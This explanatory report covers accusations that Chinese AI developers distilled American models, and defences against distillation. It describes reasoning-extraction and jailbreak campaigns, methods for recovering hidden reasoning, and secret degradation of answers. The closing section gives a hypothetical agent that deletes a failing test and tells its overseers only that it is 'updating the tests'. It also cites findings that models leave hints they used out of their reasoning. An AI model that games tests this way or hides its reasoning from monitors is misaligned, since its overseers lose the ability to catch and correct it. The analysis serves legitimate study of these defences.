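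OpenAI made more specific accusations in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routing services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. If this is true, the employees probably intended to use the outputs for training. But OpenAI sent the memo more than a year after R1 was released, so the memo is weak evidence of how DeepSeek made that model.

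In its replies to peer reviewers, which *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model, V3, could have learned from them indirectly, because some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such text. The presence of this text would also explain why V3 sometimes named OpenAI as its maker.

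The published experiments support part of that account. R1-Zero learned to reason without being fine-tuned on anyone's traces. Its base model may have been trained on traces from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, that were on the web. But reinforcement learning also improved the AIME score of Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked well enough without them.

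These experiments show that DeepSeek could have built R1's reasoning without OpenAI's traces, but not that it did. R1's training data also included examples of general tasks such as writing, and success in mathematics doesn't show where those examples came from. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 attributes the answers in that model's fine-tuning data to the company's own earlier models, with people checking some of them. OpenAI could challenge that account by publishing dated requests from before R1's release, but it hasn't.

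In February 2026, Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The senders tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, and told it to write its thinking in the language of the user's question. Google inferred that they were trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said that its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. Google did not name the organisation responsible and described such attempts as coming from companies and researchers around the world, so this campaign is not evidence against any particular Chinese developer.

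A campaign of this size could still have been useful if it had succeeded, since *s1* needed only 1,000 of Gemini's reasoning traces. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to their value, which depends on whether the distiller obtains the model's reasoning and how well it chooses the examples.

### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic has published more detail than the other companies. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 23 February 2026) accuses three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

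| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence linking them to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

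Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If it has identified the customers correctly, they broke its rules regardless of what they did with Claude's answers. Anthropic said it was highly confident in its identifications, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their platforms. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

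The content of the requests is the best public evidence that the developers intended to train on the answers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. An ordinary user might do this occasionally, but a developer that needs reasoning traces has a reason to do it thousands of times. Other prompts asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

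It is harder to tell how much of the total was distillation. Resellers ran many of the accounts. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by its volume, repetition and narrow focus. In its example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But Anthropic doesn't explain in the post how it decided which of a reseller's requests to count, or how often its method might be wrong.

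Some of the counted exchanges may also have been ordinary work. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Coding was the main subject of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, and requests to write and fix code are hard to distinguish from requests for examples of good coding. The same exchanges can also serve both purposes if a company saves its engineers' sessions and later trains on them.

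The three developers did not immediately respond to journalists' requests for comment. Outsiders can't check the request logs because Anthropic published only totals and descriptions. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it already supported export controls on AI chips and argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. That interest is a good reason to want outside confirmation, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic invented the traffic.

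Anthropic's second accusation was against operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter dated 10 June that Anthropic sent to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee. In it, Anthropic said the operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic said this was the largest such campaign against the company that it knew of. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

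The campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could send. Some accounts were probably much more active than others, but because the average is so low, the provider can see the campaign's size only after linking the accounts, and the accuracy of the total depends on those links. Freifeld's report on the letter includes less detail about how Anthropic identified Alibaba than the February post did about the other three developers. "Operators affiliated with Alibaba" could mean a research team acting on instructions or contractors working more independently.

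Even perfect records would not fully settle the second claim, because a developer might discard many of the answers it collects if they are bad or don't suit its student. But campaigns that continued for weeks probably produced some useful data, since a company would soon stop paying for useless data. The two people familiar with Chinese developers' work who spoke to Reuters also accepted that distillation contributed to those developers' progress, though they disputed its importance. It is reasonable to believe that some of the answers went into training. How much they contributed to any particular model is much less certain, and in DeepSeek's case the number of exchanges was small.

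### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The US government had begun accusing Chinese developers before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum about unauthorised distillation. It accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that a State Department cable seen by Reuters named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

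On 22 July, six days after K3's release, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of American models, including Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time for this.

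Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. He said that Fable 5 "went public on July 1" and that K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). His starting date is wrong, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud service, AWS (2026), announced the model as generally available the same day.

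Access to Fable 5 ended on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending the model a short message every minute that evening, recorded a successful reply just before 6.58 pm Pacific time and a failure at 6.59 pm (Willison 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

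Fable 5 was therefore available for a little over three days in June and for another 15 days before K3 came out on 16 July. The short June period still matters because Moonshot would have had almost five weeks to use anything it collected then.

At the average rate of the Alibaba-linked campaign, it could have collected about 1.9 million exchanges in three days, more than twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Cost would not have been an obstacle. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 4.3 billion tokens, the size of R1's fine-tuning set, would cost about $215,000, plus the cost of the prompts.

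Fine-tuning is also much quicker than pre-training. Moonshot must have done nearly all of the pre-training for a model of K3's size before Fable 5 appeared, but it could have added new examples near the end of training. The short window therefore makes it very unlikely that most of K3's ability comes from Fable 5. Xian's reply is effective against that claim, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers.

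In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. This goes further than Kratsios's accusation by saying what Moonshot used the data for. However, in their findings on Moonshot, the agencies don't say how many exchanges the company collected, when it collected them, or how they know that the data went into K3. The dates matter because data from June could have contributed to several stages of post-training, whereas data from the second week of July would hardly have been useful.

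The window is also irrelevant to whether older models were used as teachers. Five months earlier, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling its models through 3.4 million exchanges, and the agencies list Claude models going back to Sonnet 3.7.

### The advisory's lists of teachers

The three agencies' advisory, published on 8 September, is the broadest official accusation. It names all six developers and says that they took billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It lists the teacher models for most of them. According to the agencies, Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models in areas such as software engineering and customer service, and StepFun used Claude and GPT models for coding and agent work in its Step 4 model. The agencies also say that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus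 by mid-2026, which Stan (2026) also reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The findings on DeepSeek are the easiest to check. The agencies say that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" the company distilled 12 listed models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed teachers existed. It later released updated versions under similar names, so the table shows the first version that came out after each teacher, excluding cases where the gap was less than a week.

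| Teacher in the advisory | Release | First DeepSeek version it could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
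| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, since OpenAI has no products with the listed names. The first could also be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. Therefore, at most three of the 12 teachers can have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

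Later versions explain much of the mismatch. DeepSeek could have trained R1-0528 on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and V3.1 on outputs from Grok 4. V3.1 came out only two weeks after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but DeepSeek could have used those models for V3.1-Terminus, released in late September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits only if "V3" includes V3.2, which DeepSeek released in an experimental version on the same day as Sonnet 4.5 and in full two months later.

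Later versions can't resolve the problem with the campaign's dates, however. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were released in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by mid-2025. The agencies may have given the wrong end date or combined findings from several campaigns into one list. Either would be a drafting mistake and would not show that the underlying intelligence was false. But the discrepancy means readers can't use the advisory to work out which teacher contributed to which model.

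This matters most for the original models. The $5.6 million training estimate that the agencies call misleading was for the December 2024 version of V3, so at least nine of the 12 listed teachers are irrelevant to it. The relevant accusation is that DeepSeek trained the first V3 and R1 on data from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This accusation conflicts with DeepSeek's published account of V3's fine-tuning, and partly with its reply to *Nature*'s reviewers, in which it denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. The agencies' findings on DeepSeek don't include records or samples that would show who is right.

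The findings on other companies have similar problems. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro for M2.1, an updated version released in December. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers and trained on its answers without breaking any access rules, so it does not belong on a list of malicious distillation.

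A model that identifies itself correctly may still have learned from Claude. The agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax may only have wanted to put its own name on an internal tool, but the same trick would produce training examples in which Claude already uses MiniMax's name. A developer can also remove Claude's name from training examples with a simple text search.

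### Beijing's replies

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, was the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about K3. The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence", had no legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised to take all necessary measures to defend China's interests.

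The ministry rejected the accusations and also defended distillation as a common practice. These positions are compatible, but the fact that distillation is common is no evidence that the accusations are false. The ministry's statement doesn't mention the accounts, metadata or payment records that Anthropic had described in February, so it doesn't answer the claim that the exchanges took place.

It does raise two objections to the claim that American models explain Chinese progress. The first is that Chinese models are released soon after American ones. This has some force for Fable 5 and K3, but little for teachers that had been available for months. The second is that some Chinese models have world-leading abilities. A student can't get an ability from a teacher that lacks it, so a real lead in some area is evidence of the developer's own work there. But a student can start with its teacher's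 answers and then overtake the teacher through reinforcement learning, so a lead doesn't show that the developer started without help.

The article from Fudan University develops the argument about double standards, noting that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used outputs from ChatGPT-type models to build Alpaca and Vicuna in 2023 without anyone accusing them of theft. Its main commercial example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Developers found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in responses from Cursor's servers, and a co-founder then admitted that the company had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said that about a quarter of the total computing power used to build the model had gone into that base.

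An internal label on a server is much better evidence of a model's origin than the model's answers about itself in conversation. But Cursor made Composer 2 by training Kimi's weights further, rather than by training a separate model on Kimi's answers. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is a better example for Beijing, since its early post-training data came from K2.5. In both cases, the American company used a model whose weights Moonshot had published for others to use, whereas Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude.

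## Hiding reasoning and altering outputs to prevent distillation

A provider has to send its customers useful answers, and useful answers are usually good training data. To make them less useful to a distiller, the provider can show less, mainly by hiding the reasoning trace, or alter the text so that it still serves the reader but is less effective for training a student model. Researchers call the second approach antidistillation.

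### How providers came to hide reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users the answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users reasoning produced without such training. It also listed "competitive advantage" as a consideration.

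By contrast, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed its full reasoning, and its licence explicitly allowed others to distil it. For a few months, some American companies also showed their models' raw reasoning, including Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google with its early reasoning models. Google's openness allowed *s1* to collect 59,000 reasoning traces from Gemini.

Both companies began showing less of their models' reasoning in May 2025. Anthropic used a smaller model to summarize the Claude 4 models' reasoning when it was long. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, and developers who had used the full text to debug their programs complained.

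The providers' APIs can also return the full reasoning in encrypted form. A model working as an agent often stops to use a tool and needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes. The customer's program stores the encrypted text and sends it back with the next request, but only the provider can read it.

Commercial APIs now typically show only a short summary of the model's reasoning and the final answer, according to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026). Summaries from GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, and the hidden reasoning was typically about four times as long. The researchers could compare the two because OpenAI reports the number of hidden tokens on the customer's bill.

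### What a student loses without the full trace

In May 2026, Allouah and colleagues compared students trained on different kinds of output from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Students learned the most from full reasoning, less but still a useful amount from summaries, and generally the least from bare answers. In the GSM8K results given earlier, the student scored 3.4% when trained on bare answers and more than 50% when trained on written-out working. The paper calls this working from commercial models "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another, so it isn't clear how much of the gain needed the full text. GSM8K problems are primary-school maths, so a summary may contain every step.

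Short outputs can harm a student model that already reasons well. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers without the reasoning, its score on MATH-500 fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers scored 16.4%, while Meta had reported about 52% for the same model before this training, on the larger MATH collection. The tests differ, but the drop is so large that the training probably taught the model to skip steps it would otherwise have written out.

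OpenAI found the same in its own experiment, which trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Those given the exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a software developer's commentary on an OpenAI report, describes this result but doesn't give the size of the difference.

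Hiding reasoning therefore offers some protection, but distillers can work around it. Zhang and colleagues found that substitutes for the hidden reasoning can restore much of the teaching value that summaries lose. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that a student trained on substitute reasoning did slightly better on two coding tests than one trained on Claude Fable 5's own reasoning, though each result comes from a single training run and the paper advertises a data service. Wang also cites researchers who recovered some providers' hidden reasoning word for word.

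This has happened outside research too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning. The company first observed the operation in early July and has since strengthened its protections. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, as O'Shei reports. That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tested, but it is weak evidence about new ones. The protections also don't affect substitutes, which don't require the real reasoning to leak.

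### Antidistillation sampling

In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues proposed a way for a provider to keep showing a model's reasoning while making it less useful for training other models. Their method, antidistillation sampling (ADS), adjusts the teacher's sampling to favour tokens that are fairly likely under the teacher but would make a student trained on them perform worse.

The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called a proxy student. Let $p(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ the proxy's probability, $\theta$ the proxy's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the proxy's loss on the kind of problem the provider wants to protect. At a temperature of 1, the teacher draws its next token from

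$$p_{\text{ADS}}(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{\lambda h(v)}, \qquad h(v) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log q(v)$$

The term $h(v)$ measures how much training on the token $v$ would harm the proxy. Training on $v$ moves the proxy's weights a small step $\alpha$ along $\nabla_\theta \log q(v)$, the direction that makes $v$ more likely. This changes the loss by about $\alpha h(v)$, so a positive $h(v)$ means the proxy would get worse at the protected problems. The provider sets the strength of the defence, $\lambda$, and when $\lambda$ is zero the teacher writes normally.

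In the kettle example, the teacher gave "stove" 70%, "hob" 29% and "giraffe" 1%. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $h$ is −1 for "stove", +1 for "hob" and 0 for "giraffe". The probabilities become 47%, 52% and 1%, and a reader would hardly mind. But if $h$ were 8 for "giraffe", the teacher would write it 38% of the time. A large enough $\lambda h$ can make a very unlikely token common, and the adjustment applies to every token in the trace.

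Allouah and colleagues tested ADS with a 7-billion-parameter teacher distilled from R1 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the student's accuracy from about 57% to 34% and the teacher's from 87.2% to 82.1%. On MATH, the student fell from 15.2% to 9.0% and the teacher from 61.8% to 61.2%. Estimating $h$ for every token made the teacher take about three times as long on GSM8K and almost four times as long on MATH, which would be expensive for a commercial service.

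The value of $\lambda$ has to be chosen carefully. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half its size and left $\lambda$ at 0.052, the teacher's own score on GSM8K fell to 21.4%. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.027 brought it back to 81.6%. A provider would have to repeat this tuning whenever it changed the teacher or the proxy, and check the results on many tasks besides school mathematics.

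Measuring accuracy also misses some of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that ADS sometimes made the teacher switch languages partway through answering an English question. In one of Allouah and colleagues' examples, a trace about airplane seats degenerates into "raid raid raid". Both distillers and customers who pay for readable reasoning would notice these failures.

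### Editing the trace afterwards

A provider can avoid interfering with the teacher's generation by editing its output after it finishes. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training, while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent.

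They found good rewriting instructions by trial and error. One model proposed several instructions, the researchers trained proxy students on the traces that each produced, and the proposing model then saw the scores and tried again. An instruction's score was the total accuracy the proxy students lost:

$$f = \sum_{\text{proxies}} \left(\text{accuracy with original traces} - \text{accuracy with rewritten traces}\right)$$

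On GSM8K, the most effective instruction cut a 3-billion-parameter Llama student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, perhaps because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes. Ma and colleagues also found that stronger students lost more accuracy, and that the same rewriting process could embed a watermark.

These figures look much better than those for ADS, but the defence mostly works by hiding the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had released and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, with five words or fewer left in 72% of traces. The scoring rule explains how this could happen, since it rewards harm to students but doesn't reward keeping the traces informative for readers. The student's 8.6% is not far above the 3.4% that Allouah and colleagues' student reached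 with bare answers.

Ma and colleagues describe a method that removes the teacher model's self-talk and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning for it. They say that it preserves the content better than other methods but has only a limited effect on student models, so it gives less protection against distillation.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, proposed an edit designed to be hard to notice. Their method, TARS, deletes a few influential sentences, which they call thought anchors. These often plan the next step, express doubt or check earlier work, as in "Wait, I made a mistake". TARS finds them by measuring which earlier sentences the model draws on most as it writes later ones. It deletes up to $k$ of them, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks. It never removes the problem statement or the final answer.

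TARS deletes sentences after the teacher has answered, so the teacher's accuracy stayed at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K whether TARS removed five sentences or 30. Hartman and colleagues plot the students' results as curves, which fall as $k$ rises. They also compare TARS with deleting random sentences and attribute the students' losses specifically to the missing anchors.

The edits become easier to notice as $k$ increases. On MATH, a language model rated the original traces 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. Deleting up to five sentences lowered the rating to 4.34, and deleting up to 30 lowered it to 2.56. Ratings fell faster on GSM8K because its solutions are shorter, dropping from 4.89 to 3.12 at ten deletions and 1.73 at 15. An automatic check may detect the edits better than a reader would. Even five deletions raised the perplexity of MATH traces, a measure of how poorly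 another language model predicts them, by 24%, compared with 2% to 7% for ADS.

Hartman and colleagues also report that TARS held up against two simple countermeasures, while students recovered some of their accuracy against ADS. But their comparison is somewhat unfair to ADS, because the settings they tabulate for GSM8K start at a $\lambda$ of 0.08, where the teacher's own accuracy falls to 38.6%, too low for any provider to accept. Allouah and colleagues used values between 0.043 and 0.060 on that test.

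### When the student adapts to the defence

Most of these evaluations assume that the distiller trains on everything it receives and gives each answer equal weight. Real developers select their data, as the OpenThoughts and R1 recipes show. Allouah and colleagues therefore describe distillation as a game in which the provider moves first and the student responds.

Each answer $y$ has a value $v(y)$, which is high if training on it would help the student. Let $P$ be the teacher's original distribution over answers to a prompt, $R$ the distribution the provider releases and $S$ the mix the student trains on after choosing which answers to emphasise. The provider tries to make the average value of the student's training mix as low as possible, knowing that the student will try to make it as high as possible:

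$$\min_{R}\ \max_{S}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}[v(y)] \quad \text{with} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(R\,\|\,P) \le \varepsilon, \quad D_{\text{KL}}(S\,\|\,R) \le \rho$$

The first limit, averaged over prompts, keeps the released answers close enough to the originals for customers to accept them. The second is there because the student can only reweight answers it has received. If $\rho$ is zero, the student is passive and trains on the answers without reweighting them.

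For a fixed $v$, each side's best response to the other has a simple form:

$$R(y) \propto P(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}, \qquad S(y) \propto R(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}$$

The provider makes valuable answers rarer, and the student gives extra weight to those that remain. Substituting the first formula into the second gives $S(y) \propto P(y)\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v(y)}$, so a student that reweights as strongly as the provider suppresses ($\eta = \lambda$) recovers the original mix of answers. ADS is roughly the first formula with $v = -h$.

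Suppose 80% of a teacher's answers are useful (value 1) and the rest are useless (value 0). A defence with $\lambda = 2$ cuts the useful share to 35%. A student with $\eta = 2$ restores the useful answers' share of the training weight to 80%, but it has fewer distinct useful answers to learn from unless it collects about 2.3 times as many answers in total. In this example, the defence would raise the cost of a $4 million distillation campaign to about $9 million but wouldn't stop it. Real students can't judge the value of an answer perfectly, so they would recover less.

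The game also suggested a cheaper defence. Instead of calculating $h$, the provider can treat an answer as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does. The best response is then a blend of the two models, which Allouah and colleagues call a product of experts (PoE):

$$p_{\text{PoE}}(v) \propto p(v)^{1-\gamma}\,q(v)^{\gamma}$$

Here $v$ is again a single token, and $\gamma$ sets how far the teacher's choices move towards the proxy's. Suppose the proxy is the student from the earlier kettle table, which gave "stove" 40%, "hob" 20% and "giraffe" 40%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the teacher's released probabilities for these words are 59%, 28% and 13%, respectively. This makes the teacher's output a little more like a weak model's, so a student that is also weak can learn less from it.

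The next table shows accuracy for both defences against a passive student and an adaptive one that gives more weight to answers it estimates to be useful.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
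| MATH, ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, ADS appears to lower a passive student's score by 23 points, but it lowers the adaptive student's by only about five, roughly as much as it lowers the teacher's. PoE's effect shrinks from 18 points to seven. Earlier evaluations therefore largely measured how badly a defence hurts a careless distiller. The adaptive student was still a weak opponent, because it only reweighted traces it already had and never queried the teacher again. The results on MATH point the same way but are noisier, with a standard error of 2.9 points on the passive student's score against PoE.

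PoE damages the text less than ADS does. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate the traces on whether a reader could identify and check each step, and PoE's traces got more high ratings than ADS's. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing which defence had produced them mostly agreed with Claude.

These experiments all used small models, mostly on mathematics. Nobody has published a comparable test with a frontier teacher, a large student and long agent tasks, where answers differ more in value and are harder to judge. Both the adaptive student and the provider's proxy might do worse there.

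Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This figure measures volume, and the effect on students depends on what still gets through. If the Alibaba-linked campaign of 28.8 million exchanges had faced the same reduction, between 288,000 and 2.9 million would have remained. For comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 805,000 examples. A distiller that chose its questions well could still build a useful dataset from the remainder, although it would have less room to discard bad answers.

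### Secretly altering answers for suspected distillers

Degrading every customer's answers to hinder a few distillers does more harm than good. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that distillers benefit less.

The suggested alterations include shallower reasoning, different but still correct lines of reasoning, and changes of style, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The provider would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account or provider, the agencies say. They say Chinese developers already reroute requests automatically when a provider blocks them, and test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures.

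Giving a different correct proof or changing the style does little harm to an honest customer, but it may not hinder a distiller much either. Shallower reasoning is more likely to hurt a student model and, for the same reason, anyone relying on the answer. The agencies do not recommend wrong answers, according to SecureWorld's account, but a model that reasons less about a hard problem will make more mistakes.

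The number of honest customers affected depends on how sure the provider must be before it acts. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest customers. It would flag 950 distillers and 4,995 honest customers, so 84% of the people getting worse answers would be honest. A stricter detector that caught 60% of distillers and wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest customers would flag 600 distillers and about 100 honest customers.

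These rates are invented, but they show why the wording matters. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" distillation, whereas Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the recommendation applies to requests that the provider is highly confident are malicious. The second standard is much safer for customers.

The customers most at risk are those who, like distillers, send large volumes of similar requests, such as a company that runs the same kind of query over thousands of documents or a researcher who puts a whole benchmark through a model. A customer whose account is closed by mistake knows and can appeal, but one whose answers are secretly degraded may conclude that the model is bad at the task, or may trust a shallow analysis of a contract or a safety problem. SecureWorld adds that, now the practice is public, any heavy user has reason to wonder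 whether their own answers are being degraded.

Secrecy therefore helps the defence but prevents anyone from correcting its mistakes. A provider could limit the harm by acting only on strong evidence, avoiding changes that reduce accuracy, and having staff review flagged accounts regularly. It could also refuse service openly where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

### What users and safety researchers lose

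Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens but can't read them. O’Shei objects that people running agents need this text to trace what went wrong, and that it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. For instance, an agent that can't fix a program might decide to delete the test that the program fails. Someone reading its full reasoning might see this plan and stop the agent in time, but a summary might mention only that the agent is "updating the tests".

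A provider can still monitor the hidden reasoning, as OpenAI intended with o1. But it doesn't know each customer's systems and rules, so it will miss some actions that the customer would recognise as wrong. Outsiders also have to trust the provider's account of what it finds.

Summaries add a second source of error for researchers studying a model's reasoning, which may already be incomplete. In 2025, a team at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models' reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1's did in 39%. Both models showed their raw reasoning at the time, so outsiders could repeat the test. With a model that shows only a summary, they couldn't tell whether the hint was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

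The same experiment shows that raw reasoning is limited as evidence, because a model that usually fails to mention what influenced it can omit those influences from a full trace too. The full text is still better evidence than a summary. Hartman and colleagues point out that a summary can also introduce claims that the reasoning never contained.

Altered reasoning may be worse for researchers than hidden reasoning, because they might not know that anything is missing. TARS first removes the sentences in which a model expresses doubt, makes plans and checks itself. These are among the sentences safety researchers most want to read, and without them the model appears more certain than it was. ADS instead changes the reasoning as the model writes it, so the trace is genuine but comes from a model that is behaving unusually.

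The three agencies recognise part of this problem. According to SecureWorld, they say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to responses. This helps researchers the provider knows, but not those who test a model through an ordinary account so that the company can't give them special treatment. Telling researchers that a response was altered also doesn't show them the original text.

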